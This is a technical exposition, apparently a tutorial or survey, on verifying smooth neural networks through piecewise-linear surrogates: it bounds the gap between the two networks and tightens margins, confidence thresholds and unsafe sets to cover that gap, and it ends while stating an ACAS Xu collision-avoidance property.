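# Tightening verification requirements by a margin that covers the error of a surrogate network

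## The smooth network, its piecewise-linear surrogate and the bound on their difference

Neural network verification tries to prove that a statement about a trained network's output holds for every input in a region, which testing individual inputs cannot do. The networks treated here pass a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds constants, and applies a simple curve, the activation function, to every result. The last layer produces the outputs. A classifier has one output, or score, per class, and picks the class with the highest score.

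A verifier checks whether a network satisfies a given property. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form of such a property as "if the input lies in one set, then the output lies in another". The best-known case for classifiers is robustness, which requires every input within some perturbation radius r of a given input to receive the same class as that input. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this through the classification margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The network is robust at r if the smallest margin in the ball of radius r around the given input is above zero.

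The verdict may be true, false or unknown. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. An exact verifier is both sound and complete.

### Why exact methods want straight pieces

Exact verification developed mainly around the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function that returns its input z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its graph consists of two straight pieces. If we fix which piece applies at each neuron, the network is a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus constants) on the inputs that agree with that choice. When the input region and the set of forbidden outputs have flat sides, checking whether any of these inputs breaks the property is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve quickly. A network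 with n ReLU neurons allows at most 2ⁿ choices, so a verifier can check them all in finite time.

The exact methods differ in how they organise that search. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) treats the choices as logical variables and rules out combinations that no input can produce. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) gives each ReLU a variable w that must be 0 or 1, and ties the neuron's output t to its input z with four inequalities: t ≥ z, t ≥ 0, t ≤ z + L(1 − w) and t ≤ Lw, where L is a known limit on the size of z. Setting w = 1 forces t = z, and w = 0 forces t = 0. Branch and bound starts with a rough, quickly computed bound on the outputs over the whole problem, and splits the problem into smaller ones wherever that bound is inconclusive. All of these methods can take very long, because exact verification is NP-hard, as Li and colleagues recall, and the number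 of activation patterns grows rapidly with the size of the network.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 with no straight pieces. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has none either. No finite list of choices turns a tanh network into an affine map, so the argument above does not apply. Li and colleagues list several verifiers for smooth activations that enclose the curve between simpler bounds and, in some cases, refine the enclosure by branching. These verifiers are sound, but they can fail to prove a true property when the enclosure is loose.

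Another route is to change the network. Let f be the original network, which is deployed with smooth activations, and build a surrogate network g by replacing each activation with a piecewise-linear function. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) proves that any continuous function with finitely many straight pieces equals a constant plus a weighted sum of ReLUs, in which each ReLU accounts for the change of slope at one breakpoint. The surrogate is therefore a larger ReLU network, and tools written for ReLU networks can handle it directly.

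The network f(x) = (2 tanh x, 0.6) has one input and two scores, and is small enough to check by hand. At the given input x = 1, the scores are 1.523 and 0.6, and the first class is the correct one. The surrogate g keeps the constant 0.6 and replaces tanh with straight line segments that join its values at multiples of a spacing h. For h = 1 and inputs between 0 and 2, the first score of g is 1.523·ReLU(x) − 1.118·ReLU(x − 1).

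A proof that g has a property does not by itself show that f has it. When h = 2, the first score of g at x = 1 is 0.964, halfway between its values at 0 and 2, while the first score of f at x = 1 is 1.523. An exact verifier run on g correctly returns true for the property "the first score at x = 1 is below 1", but the property is false for f.

### The output-gap bound

What connects the two networks is an output-gap bound. This is a number ε for which there is a proof that

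|fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)| ≤ ε for every output i and every input x in a stated region D.

The region D must contain every input that the property covers. For robustness at radius r, that is the whole ball of radius r, so a bound proved only on a smaller ball is not enough. A bound proved on a larger region is still valid, so a single ε computed over all inputs of interest can be used in every query. However, the largest gap over a large region may be much greater than the largest gap near the input being verified.

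Because the absolute values are taken one output at a time, this is a bound in the maximum norm. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) leaves the norm open, defining the gap as the supremum, over the input set, of the norm of the difference between the two output vectors. Before using a published ε, one has to check which norm it refers to. A bound on the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared differences) also bounds the error of each output, though often pessimistically. A maximum-norm bound does not limit the Euclidean error to the same value, since ten outputs that are each off by 0.1 give a Euclidean error of 0.316.

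Finally, ε must come from a proof, because it has to be an upper bound on the difference between f and g. The largest difference found by running both on many inputs is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

### The error of one interpolated activation

For a single activation the proof is a standard piece of calculus. Let φ be the smooth activation and p the straight line that meets it at two neighbouring points a and b, a distance h apart. Fix a point z between them, write e for the error φ(z) − p(z), and consider the function

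q(t) = φ(t) − p(t) − e·(t − a)(t − b) / ((z − a)(z − b)).

It is zero at a, at z and at b. Between two zeros of a smooth function its derivative must vanish somewhere, so q′ has at least two zeros and q″ has at least one, at some point c. The line p has no second derivative, and q″(c) = 0 therefore gives e = ½·φ″(c)·(z − a)(z − b). The product (z − a)(b − z) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4. Hence

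|φ(z) − p(z)| ≤ (h²/8)·M,

where M is the largest absolute value of φ″ between a and b.

The second derivative of tanh is −2u(1 − u²), where u = tanh z. Its absolute value peaks at 4/(3√3), or about 0.770, when u = ±1/√3. For GELU the maximum is 2/√(2π), or about 0.798, at z = 0, so the two activations need almost the same spacing for the same accuracy.

In the example, the first score is twice a tanh, which doubles the error, so the bound becomes 2·(h²/8)·0.770, or about 0.192h². The second score is the same constant in both networks and adds no error. The joined points extend along the whole real line, so the bound ε holds for every real x. The table compares ε with the largest actual gap, found by locating the point in each segment where the slope of tanh equals the slope of the line.

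| Spacing h | Bound ε from the formula | Largest actual gap | First score of g at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 1.523 |
| 1 | 0.192 | 0.163 | 1.523 |
| 2 | 0.770 | 0.565 | 0.964 |

The formula is nearly tight for the fine spacing. For the coarse spacing it overstates the gap by more than a third, because it uses a single curvature for the whole segment from 0 to 2, and tanh has that curvature only near 0.66.

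Halving h divides the bound by four but doubles the number of pieces. The extra pieces make exact verification take longer, which limits how small h can be. Schwartz and colleagues tested their method on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, whose activation functions are learned, and gave a MILP solver 1,000 seconds for each problem. On their largest network, with 53,248 parameters, the solver ran out of time for all but the smallest numbers of pieces. In practice, then, ε stays noticeably above zero, and the proof has to account for it.

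### From one neuron to the outputs

In a deeper network, the error of an early neuron changes the input of later ones, so Schwartz and colleagues carry it forward layer by layer. If a neuron receives z in f and a slightly different value ẑ in g, its two outputs differ by at most e + Λ|z − ẑ|, where e is the neuron's interpolation error and Λ is the steepest slope of the activation over the neuron's range. Multiplying these differences by the absolute values of the weights bounds the error entering the next layer. The difference in each network output is then at most the sum of all the interpolation errors, each multiplied by that neuron's sensitivity. (The example has one neuron, with sensitivity 2.) This bound is valid but often loose. If two neurons both come out 0.01 too high and feed the next one with weights 1 and −1, their errors cancel, but the bound still includes 0.02. Schwartz and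 colleagues say that their sum is not guaranteed to be tight, and use it mainly to decide which neurons should get more pieces.

Xiang and Shao bound the difference directly. They run the two networks in parallel on the same input, pad the shallower one with layers that pass their values on unchanged, and add a final layer that subtracts one set of outputs from the other, so the merged network outputs exactly f(x) − g(x). A reachability tool then computes a set containing all outputs that a region of inputs can produce, and ε is the largest norm in that set. How useful this bound is depends on the pair of networks. For a randomly generated network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and a surrogate with two layers of 10, ε was 26.12. For 27 networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with surrogates of the same small size, ε ranged from 0.0013 to 0.1838.

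Both networks in those trials used ReLU. With a smooth f, the merged network still contains tanh neurons, which exact methods cannot handle, so a sound enclosure has to bound its output. Sharper ways of computing this bound exist, and they affect the size of the margin. The reason to use g anyway is the hope that f − g is small enough for even a crude bound on it to give a small margin, while the exact verifier handles the difficult part of the problem on g.

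### What can invalidate the bound

The simplest way for the bound to fail is an input outside the region. Suppose we build the surrogate for h = 1 from only the points 0, 1 and 2 and extend its last line beyond 2. At x = 4 the first score of g is 2.738 and that of f is 1.999. The gap of 0.739 is almost four times the ε of 0.192 that held between 0 and 2, and it keeps growing as x increases. Hidden neurons can also leave their range, which is easier to overlook. The layer-by-layer argument needs both z and ẑ to lie in the interval on which the interpolation error was established, so an interval computed from the behaviour of f alone may be slightly too narrow for g.

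When a sampled error is too low, the mistake is harder to notice. In the example, a check at the multiples of h finds a gap of zero for all three spacings, because g meets f there by construction. A finer grid gives a better estimate but still does not bound the error between grid points. Schwartz and colleagues measure the error of each activation on a grid and derive the missing correction, which is the sum of the largest slopes of φ and its replacement, multiplied by the grid step. For one tanh with h = 2 on the segment from 0 to 2, a grid step of 0.1 gives a measured error of 0.282 and a correction of 0.148. The total of 0.431 is worse than the 0.385 that the interpolation formula gives without any sampling. With a step of 0.01, the total falls to 0.297. The correction is therefore small when the grid is fine, but Schwartz and colleagues left it out of their experiments, judging it negligible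 in the cases they inspected by hand, with 1,000 grid points per activation. They are probably right about its size, but without the correction the result is an estimate, not a strict bound.

A MILP solver that maximises f − g keeps both the best value found so far and an upper limit on what remains possible, and stops when the two agree to within a tolerance. Only the upper limit may serve as ε. Even that limit is computed in floating point, which rounds after every operation, and Szász and colleagues warn that the solvers behind supposedly exact methods may include heuristics that break soundness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found concrete inputs that showed two verifiers to be unsound. The standard precaution is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The table above breaks this rule by rounding 0.1925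 down to 0.192. This does no harm there, since the actual gap is 0.163, but in general such rounding would invalidate the proof.

Rounding also matters, because the f in the definition of ε is a function on real numbers, while the deployed network is a program whose results depend on precision and the order of operations. For example, Szász and colleagues note that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. They built networks whose behaviour depends on such details of the environment, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of the deployed versions.

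Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates from a formally verified certifier that assumes real arithmetic, using three image classifiers. For the models as trained, the search found them only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and found none for test images at the usual radii. Murray then altered the model for handwritten digits by adding a constant of one million to every neuron of the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, the search found an image within that radius that the program classified differently. In the running example, a handful of single-precision rounding errors adds up to less than a millionth, while the smallest ε is 0.048.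 Rounding is therefore likely to add little to the gap for unaltered networks, but a proof still has to include it.

Murray's remedy works like the output-gap bound. It limits how far the floating-point outputs can depart from the real-valued ones over the whole ball, and raises the required margin by that amount. The theory assumes activations that a computer evaluates without rounding, which excludes tanh. Murray expects that covering activations like tanh would add one more term to the bound. That term would depend on the software because, as Manino and colleagues point out, the C standard library leaves the exact results of such functions to each implementation. Verifying the program code directly would avoid the problem, but it is not yet practical. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 small neural-network programs and got, on average, 11% correct verdicts and 3%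 incorrect ones. Supplying explicit code for the mathematical functions did not visibly improve the results.

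## Requiring a larger classification margin

Suppose that ε bounds the gap between f and g over the whole ball of radius r around an input, and let k be the correct class. At any point x in the ball, the score fₖ(x) is at most ε below gₖ(x). Every other score fⱼ(x) is at most ε above gⱼ(x), so the highest of the other scores is also at most ε higher in f than in g. The classification margin can therefore lose ε twice:

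margin of f at x ≥ margin of g at x − 2ε.

At the point in the ball where the margin of f is smallest, that margin is at least the margin of g minus 2ε. The margin of g there is no smaller than its own minimum over the ball, so the worst-case margin of f is at least the worst-case margin of g minus 2ε, even when the two minima lie at different points. The tightened requirement for a classifier is therefore that the worst-case margin of g be above 2ε, which ensures that f is robust at radius r.

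The margin of g must be strictly greater than 2ε, because a margin of exactly 2ε still allows a tie between the two best classes of f. Solvers work with non-strict inequalities, so it is natural to negate the condition and ask the solver whether the ball contains an input at which the margin of g is at most 2ε. If the solver proves that there is none, f is robust. The verifier needs no change, because one can subtract 2ε from the constant that g adds to the score of class k and run the ordinary robustness check on the altered network.

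### Why no smaller requirement is safe

If we know only g and ε, we cannot weaken the requirement that the margin exceed 2ε. Suppose the worst-case margin of g is μ, where 0 < μ ≤ 2ε, and g attains it at x*. Define f by lowering the score of class k by ε and raising every other score by ε, at every input. Each score of f differs from the matching score of g by exactly ε, so ε is a valid output-gap bound. The margin of f at x* is μ − 2ε, which is zero or negative, so f is not robust. The network g is also within ε of itself, and it is robust. A rule that uses only g and ε gives the same answer for both networks, so it must not certify either.

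This f is piecewise linear, but the construction can be adapted to smooth networks if μ is strictly below 2ε. A tanh network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a closed ball as closely as we like. We can therefore shift the scores by slightly less than ε and leave the rest of the tolerance for the approximation error. The resulting network is within ε of g and has a negative margin at x*.

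The construction relies on two errors of full size, in opposite directions, at the point where g has its smallest margin. A real surrogate need not err like this, as the running example f(x) = (2 tanh x, 0.6) shows. With spacing h = 0.5, ε is 0.048 and the rule requires a margin of 0.096. For r = 0.63, the ball around x = 1 runs from 0.37 to 1.63. The first score increases with x in both networks, so both have their smallest margin at 0.37, where it is 0.108 for f and 0.084 for g. The network f is robust on this ball, but the rule cannot prove it because the margin of g is below 0.096.

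The second score is the constant 0.6 in both networks, so the difference between the two scores can be off by at most 0.048. A pairwise bound would therefore require a margin of only that much, which g has. Pairwise bounds take more work to compute for deeper networks, and the radius lost in this example needs its own calculation. At the coarser spacing h = 2, the rule requires a margin of 1.540, but the margin of g at x = 1 is 0.364, so the rule fails even for the given input alone.

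### A bound in another norm

Some methods bound the Euclidean norm of the difference d = f(x) − g(x) instead of its largest entry. Let ε₂ be a proved bound on this norm over the ball. The lead of class k over class j changes by dₖ − dⱼ when we pass from g to f. Because (dₖ − dⱼ)² ≤ 2(dₖ² + dⱼ²), this change is at most √2·ε₂, so a worst-case margin of g above √2·ε₂ is enough to verify f. The factor √2 is the best possible, because one score can fall by ε₂/√2 while another rises by the same amount, which changes the lead by exactly √2·ε₂.

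The norm that gives the smaller required margin depends on how the error is spread across the outputs. If ten outputs are each off by 0.1, the maximum-norm rule requires a margin of 0.2 and the Euclidean rule requires 0.447. If one output is off by 0.1 and the others are exact, the required margins are 0.2 and 0.141. With only two classes, the Euclidean length of the error is at most √2 times its largest entry, so an exact Euclidean bound never requires a larger margin than an exact maximum-norm bound. For a bound on the sum of the absolute differences, the required margin equals the bound.

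### The transfer theorem for pruned networks

Li and colleagues proved the 2ε rule for a different pair of networks. Their g is a pruned copy of f, from which they have removed some of the weights so that the solver has fewer binary choices to make. They first show that the margins of any two score vectors differ by at most twice the largest difference between matching scores. They then apply this at every point of the ball. Let L and U be proved lower and upper bounds on the worst-case margin of g. In the notation used here (they write τ for the output-gap bound and ε for the perturbation radius), the theorem is

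L − 2ε ≤ worst-case margin of f ≤ U + 2ε.

If L is above 2ε, f is robust. If U is at most −2ε, f is not robust.

The lower half works with any sound verifier, exact or not, since a loose L only makes a proof harder to get. For the upper half, U can be the margin of g at any single input in the ball, because the minimum margin is no larger than that. But anyone who has such an input can run f on it to see whether f misclassifies it, without using ε. The upper half is therefore mainly useful when a solver returns a bound without an input. Li and colleagues also apply the theorem to a whole test set. The share of inputs with L above 2ε is a lower limit on the share that f classifies correctly throughout the ball, and one minus the share with U at most −2ε is an upper limit.

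The proof requires only a bound on every score that holds over the whole ball. It doesn't rely on pruning, so the theorem applies unchanged when f is smooth and g is piecewise linear.

However, Li and colleagues' formula for the bound does not work for a surrogate. For each layer, it multiplies the change in the weights by the largest activation entering the layer and by the norms of the later weight matrices, then adds up the layers. A surrogate changes the activation function but keeps all the weights, so every term would be zero and the formula would give ε = 0, although the actual gap in the running example is 0.047 at h = 0.5. The formula also requires that both networks add the same constants and that the slope of the activation function never exceeds 1. Tanh meets the slope condition, but the slope of GELU reaches about 1.13 at z = √2, which over ten layers could magnify an early error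 by a further factor of more than three.

The general lemma behind the formula does apply. It carries the error forward layer by layer, much like the method of Schwartz and colleagues, and again gives 0.048 in the example. Li and colleagues report no experiment on the transfer, so their paper doesn't show how large the bound becomes for networks of practical size.

### Requirements with a condition attached

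Some requirements have the form "if a condition holds, then a conclusion holds", where the condition depends on the network's output. The conclusion must become stricter on g, as before, but the condition must become looser. It has to hold on g wherever it holds on f, because otherwise the proof on g skips inputs that the property of f covers.

In the running example with h = 2, the property "if the first score exceeds 1, then x exceeds 1" is true of g, whose first score reaches 1 only at x = 1.037, but false of f, whose first score is above 1 from x = 0.55 onwards. The conclusion concerns only the input, so it needs no margin, and the whole error comes from the condition. Since the two first scores differ by at most 0.770, f's first score can exceed 1 only where g's exceeds 0.230. With the threshold lowered to 0.230, the property fails on g, for instance at x = 0.5, so it is no longer wrongly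 proved for f. Raising the threshold to 1.770, by analogy with the margin rule, would have skipped even more inputs than the original threshold of 1.

The same problem arises with the confidence of a classifier. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) wanted a guarantee for all inputs instead of one ball at a time. A network that predicts more than one class cannot give every pair of nearby inputs the same class, because some pairs lie on either side of a decision boundary. Athavale and colleagues therefore require all close x and x′ to receive the same class only if the confidence at x is above a threshold κ. The property also covers fairness, where x and x′ differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender and are close in everything else. They acknowledge that a network whose confidence never exceeds κ satisfies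 the property trivially.

Confidence here means the largest output of softmax, which turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities by dividing each exp(zᵢ) by the sum of all the exponentials. The original network f has ReLU hidden layers and exact softmax, so softmax is its only smooth part. The network g computes the same scores but replaces softmax with a piecewise-linear function. Athavale and colleagues put two copies of g side by side, one for x and one for x′, and pass them to Marabou, a verifier that is complete for piecewise-linear networks.

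They build the replacement in three steps. The probability of class i equals σ(zᵢ − S), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the sigmoid function and S is the logarithm of the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the other classes. Next, S lies between the largest other score, M, and M + log(n − 1), so

σ(zᵢ − M − log(n − 1)) ≤ probability of class i ≤ σ(zᵢ − M).

Finally, the surrogate approximates σ with 35 line segments, to within an error δ of at most 0.005. It uses the lower bound and subtracts δ, so its confidence stays below the true one.

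Two formulas in the paper give the lower bound with +log(n − 1), which should be −log(n − 1). For three equal scores, the true probability is 1/3, but the printed formula gives σ(log 2) = 2/3. With the minus sign, it gives 1/3. The proof uses the minus sign, so the error does not affect the theorem.

How far below the true confidence can the surrogate be? Write a for exp(M − zᵢ), which is at most 1 when class i has the highest score. The distance between the upper and lower bounds is then a(n − 2) / ((a + 1)((n − 1)a + 1)). Setting the derivative to zero puts the maximum at a = 1/√(n − 1), and adding the sigmoid error on both sides gives

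b = (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ.

If the true confidence at x exceeds κ, the surrogate's confidence exceeds κ − b. Athavale and colleagues conclude that proving the property for g with the threshold κ − b also proves it for f with the threshold κ.

Their theorem requires the surrogate's confidence to be above one half. This ensures that f and g agree on the top class, because the true probability is at least as large as the surrogate's and a class with more than half of the probability must be the top class. For the condition to hold at every x that the property covers, κ − b must be at least one half. The table gives the consequences for δ = 0.005.

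| Classes | Error bound b | Smallest usable κ (rounded up) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.51 | none |

With ten classes, κ would have to be above 1, so the theorem is of no use for a classifier of handwritten digits. Athavale and colleagues say their approach handles only networks with two to five outputs.

The proof also assumes that f and g agree on the class of x′, although the confidence at x′ may be one half or lower. This gap is easy to close because the two networks share the same scores. If the piecewise-linear sigmoid is increasing, the class with the highest score also gets the highest value in g, whatever the confidence. In this setting, then, only the condition needs a margin, not the conclusion.

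### Which thresholds the published runs support

Athavale and colleagues trained networks of up to 50 neurons on four tabular datasets. For German Credit, which has two classes of credit risk, Marabou found violations of robustness at thresholds κ below 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75. For Adult (predicting income), Law School (passing the bar exam) and COMPAS (reoffending, with three classes), it proved robustness above 0.5 in 50 seconds or less. In the fairness tests, the German Credit network passed at 0.5 for both gender and age. The COMPAS network failed for gender at every threshold. For ethnicity, it failed at 0.5 and 0.99 and passed at 0.999, where verification took almost three hours.

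What these results prove depends on whether the thresholds are those for f or those given to the solver. According to the paper, a three-class network can be certified for κ by running the analysis at κ − 0.171. This omits the sigmoid error of 2δ = 0.01, so the shift should be 0.182. The paper also takes the error for two classes to be zero, but its own theorem gives 0.01. If the thresholds are those given to the solver, the German Credit run at 0.75 supports the claim for κ = 0.76, which is a small difference, but the COMPAS run at 0.5 supports it only for κ = 0.69. If 0.5 is instead the threshold for f, the shifted run would have been at about 0.32, where the side condition fails.

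The fairness result at 0.999 is the hardest to interpret. Athavale and colleagues describe the COMPAS counterexamples as lying between 0.828 and 0.999, which suggests a run at 0.828. They also ran the real network on a counterexample, found a confidence of 0.969, and concluded that the network is unfair below 0.969, fair above 0.999 and undecided in between. The conclusion about unfairness is solid because it rests on a concrete pair of inputs. But for three classes, the surrogate's confidence at an input with true confidence 0.969 is at least 0.93, even with the largest sigmoid error, so a run at 0.828 would have had to report that pair as a violation. The recorded result is a proof, so the solver most likely received 0.999 itself. In that case the theorem gives no guarantee, since 0.999 + 0.182 is more than 1.

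The network may still be fair above 0.999, because b is the worst case over all confidences and the softmax bounds get closer together as the confidence approaches 1. Also, the paper's description of the code mentions only subtracting the largest other score, with no log(n − 1) term and no δ. If the code does only that, the surrogate's confidence is never more than 0.005 below the true one, and a much smaller shift is enough. But even 0.005 is too much at a threshold of 0.999, so the claim would need a finer argument about the last segment of the sigmoid.

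A simpler condition avoids the sigmoid altogether. If class i has probability above κ, every other class has probability below 1 − κ, and the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their scores. Therefore

zᵢ − zⱼ > log(κ/(1 − κ)) for every other class j.

These inequalities are linear, so an exact verifier can use them directly. For two classes they are equivalent to the original condition, and a threshold of 0.75 means a lead of log 3, or about 1.10. For n classes they also admit some inputs with confidence below κ, down to κ/(κ + (n − 1)(1 − κ)). At κ = 0.99 this bound is 0.98 for three classes and 0.92 for ten. The shifted threshold admits inputs with confidence down to 0.81 for three classes and does not work for ten.

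*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), a paper on proving that two networks agree wherever one of them is confident, also replaces the 35 segments with a single flat-sided region in the space of scores. The region depends on the threshold, and the paper reports that this approach is clearly more precise for any number of classes, especially near a threshold of 1. Its tool certified 327% more queries of this kind than the general verifier α,β-CROWN. The tool also bounds the difference between the two networks directly, so the softmax treatment may not account for much of this gain.

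### Conditions and conclusions for a smooth network

When the hidden layers of f are smooth, the scores are uncertain, and both halves of the property need a margin. Let κ > 1/2 and λ = log(κ/(1 − κ)). If f assigns class i to x with confidence above κ, its score for i exceeds every other score by more than λ, so in g the lead is more than λ − 2ε. If class i leads by more than 2ε in g at x′, f also chooses i there. The tightened requirement is therefore that whenever class i leads by more than λ − 2ε in g at x, it must lead by more than 2ε in g at every x′ close to x. The region where the error bound ε holds must contain both x and x′.

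With ε = 0.048 and κ = 0.9, λ is 2.197 and the condition on g becomes a lead of 2.101, which for two classes is a confidence of 0.891. This change is small, but a larger ε can widen the condition so much that the requirement fails on g even though the property holds for f.

Changing the property can remove one of the two margins. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found the 2024 definition too restrictive because it counts a confident input next to an unconfident one of another class as a violation. Their symmetric version requires equal classes only when both confidences are above κ, which suits systems that send unconfident cases to a person. With a smooth f, both confidences are part of the condition, and each threshold on the lead drops from λ to λ − 2ε. The conclusion needs no margin as long as λ is at least 2ε,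 because at each input the same class then leads in f and g. For ε = 0.048, this holds for every κ above 0.53.

The 2026 paper also reports verifying ReLU networks with one layer of 500 neurons or six layers of 50, and says the 2024 method can handle up to 15 ReLU neurons. A surrogate needs several ReLUs to approximate each smooth neuron. If each smooth activation has eight breakpoints, and each breakpoint takes one ReLU, 500 ReLUs correspond to about 60 neurons of the original network.

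## Enlarging the unsafe set in reachability queries

Some properties concern more than which class scores highest. For example, a controller's steering command may have to stay between two limits. Many such properties are easiest to state with sets of outputs. The reachable set of f contains every output f(x) for inputs x in the region that the property covers. The unsafe set U contains the outputs that must never occur, and the safe set S contains all the others. The property holds if the reachable set does not intersect U, or equivalently lies inside S. For robustness, U contains every score vector in which some other class scores at least as high as the correct one.

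Assume that the output-gap bound ε holds over the whole input region. Then f(x) is within ε of g(x), meaning that no single output differs by more than ε. The enlarged unsafe set U⁺ consists of U and every point within ε of it, and the tightened requirement is that the reachable set of g does not intersect U⁺. This is enough because if f(x) were in U for some input x, g(x) would be within ε of it and therefore in U⁺, which contradicts the proof on g.

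As with the classification margin, checking g against a smaller set cannot guarantee safety if we know only g and ε. If g(x*) is within ε of a forbidden output u, adding the constant vector u − g(x*) to the outputs of g gives a network that is within ε of g everywhere and outputs u at x*.

### Three forms of the same check

Instead of enlarging U, we can shrink the safe set to S⁻, which keeps only those outputs whose whole ε-neighbourhood lies in S. Or we can leave U and S alone and enlarge the reachable set of g by ε. The following statements are equivalent:

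- The reachable set of g does not meet U⁺.
- The reachable set of g lies inside S⁻.
- The enlarged reachable set of g does not meet U.

The three statements are equivalent because each fails exactly when some reachable output y of g is within ε of some forbidden output u. For U⁺, this follows from the definition. An output y lies outside S⁻ if a point within ε of it is outside S, and every point outside S is forbidden. The enlarged reachable set meets U if some u is within ε of some y. Only one of the three forms should be applied, because enlarging both the reachable set and the unsafe set would count the error twice.

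The choice is a matter of convenience. Exact verifiers search for an input that breaks the property and never compute the reachable set, so enlarging U is easiest for them because it changes only the query. A reachability tool can compute the set for g once, enlarge it once, and compare it with any number of unsafe sets. Shrinking the safe set makes it easy to see whether the requirement can be met. For example, if an output must stay between −0.1 and 0.1 and ε is 0.15, S⁻ is empty and no surrogate can pass.

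The equivalence requires the error to have the same limit in both directions. If f can exceed g by up to 0.1 but never falls below it, the reachable set has to be extended upwards, whereas the unsafe set has to be extended downwards.

### Shifting one linear constraint

Suppose that U is given by one linear inequality, a·y ≤ b, where a·y stands for a₁y₁ + … + aₘyₘ. An output y belongs to U⁺ if a change d, with no entry larger than ε in size, can bring it into U. The change that lowers a·y the most takes dᵢ = −ε where aᵢ is positive and dᵢ = ε where aᵢ is negative. It lowers a·y by ε times the sum of the |aᵢ|, so U⁺ is the set

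a·y ≤ b + ε(|a₁| + … + |aₘ|).

If the error is bounded by ε in another norm, the shift is ε times the dual norm of a, which is the largest value of a·d over all d of norm at most 1. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values, as above. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the sum of absolute values is the maximum norm. The lead of one class over another has coefficients 1 and −1, so the shift is 2ε for an error bound in the maximum norm, √2·ε for the Euclidean norm and ε for the sum of absolute values. These are the margins derived earlier for classifiers.

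If the outputs have different error bounds ε₁, …, εₘ, the shift is |a₁|ε₁ + … + |aₘ|εₘ. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) prove this formula for models of physical systems in *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems*. In the running example with h = 0.5, the shift is 0.048, the same margin as the pairwise bound gives, because the second score has no error.

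### Several constraints at once

We can shift the constraints one by one if they describe the safe set S, but not in general if they describe the unsafe set U. If S is a polyhedron, an output is safe when it satisfies all the linear inequalities in a list, and U is the union of the regions where one of them fails. Enlarging a union gives the union of the enlarged parts, so the separate shifts are exact. Robustness requirements have this form.

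If U itself is a polyhedron, an output is forbidden only when it satisfies all the inequalities. Shifting each one still gives a set that contains U⁺, so any proof remains valid. However, the set can be much too large, because each inequality is shifted for its own worst-case error, and there may be no single error that is worst for all of them.

Take the wedge |y₂| ≤ 0.1·y₁, which has its tip at the origin and opens to the right. It combines the inequalities y₂ − 0.1·y₁ ≤ 0 and −y₂ − 0.1·y₁ ≤ 0. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 1.1 in both, so the shifted version is

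|y₂| ≤ 0.1·y₁ + 1.1ε,

and its tip is at y₁ = −11ε. No point of the wedge has a negative y₁, so the true enlargement ends at y₁ = −ε. With a Euclidean bound the dual norm is 1.005 and the tip moves by about 10ε, against a true enlargement that again reaches only ε. A surrogate output at (−5ε, 0) is five times as far from the wedge as the error can carry it, yet it satisfies both shifted inequalities and the verifier reports a violation. Narrower wedges are worse. For a slope of 0.01, the tip moves by 101ε.

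In this example, adding one redundant inequality before shifting fixes the error. Every point of the wedge satisfies y₁ ≥ 0, and shifting this condition gives y₁ ≥ −ε, which cuts off the false tip and leaves exactly U⁺ for the maximum norm. A more general remedy is to leave the inequalities unchanged and give the solver one extra variable dᵢ between −ε and ε for each output. The solver then checks whether some input x and some d put g(x) + d into U. This is exact for every polyhedron, and the new variables are continuous, so they add no binary choices.

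Tran and colleagues also shift the inequalities of an unsafe polyhedron one by one. They recommend a separate bound for each output rather than a Euclidean neighbourhood of U, because no single bound exceeds the Euclidean norm of all of them. This is right for one inequality but not for the wedge. With a bound of ε on both outputs, the Euclidean neighbourhood has radius √2·ε, while the shifted tip is 11ε away.

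### The aircraft-collision property

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system, uses 45 networks. Each network takes five inputs that describe the position and speed of an approaching aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. *SpecRepair* (2021), a paper on repairing networks that violate required properties, lists the advice in the order clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex*.

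The third property covers situations in which the other aircraft is directly ahead, where the network must never advise "clear of conflict". The unsafe set therefore contains the outputs in which y₁ is the lowest score:

y₁ ≤ y₂, y₁ ≤ y₃, y₁ ≤ y₄ and y₁ ≤ y₅.

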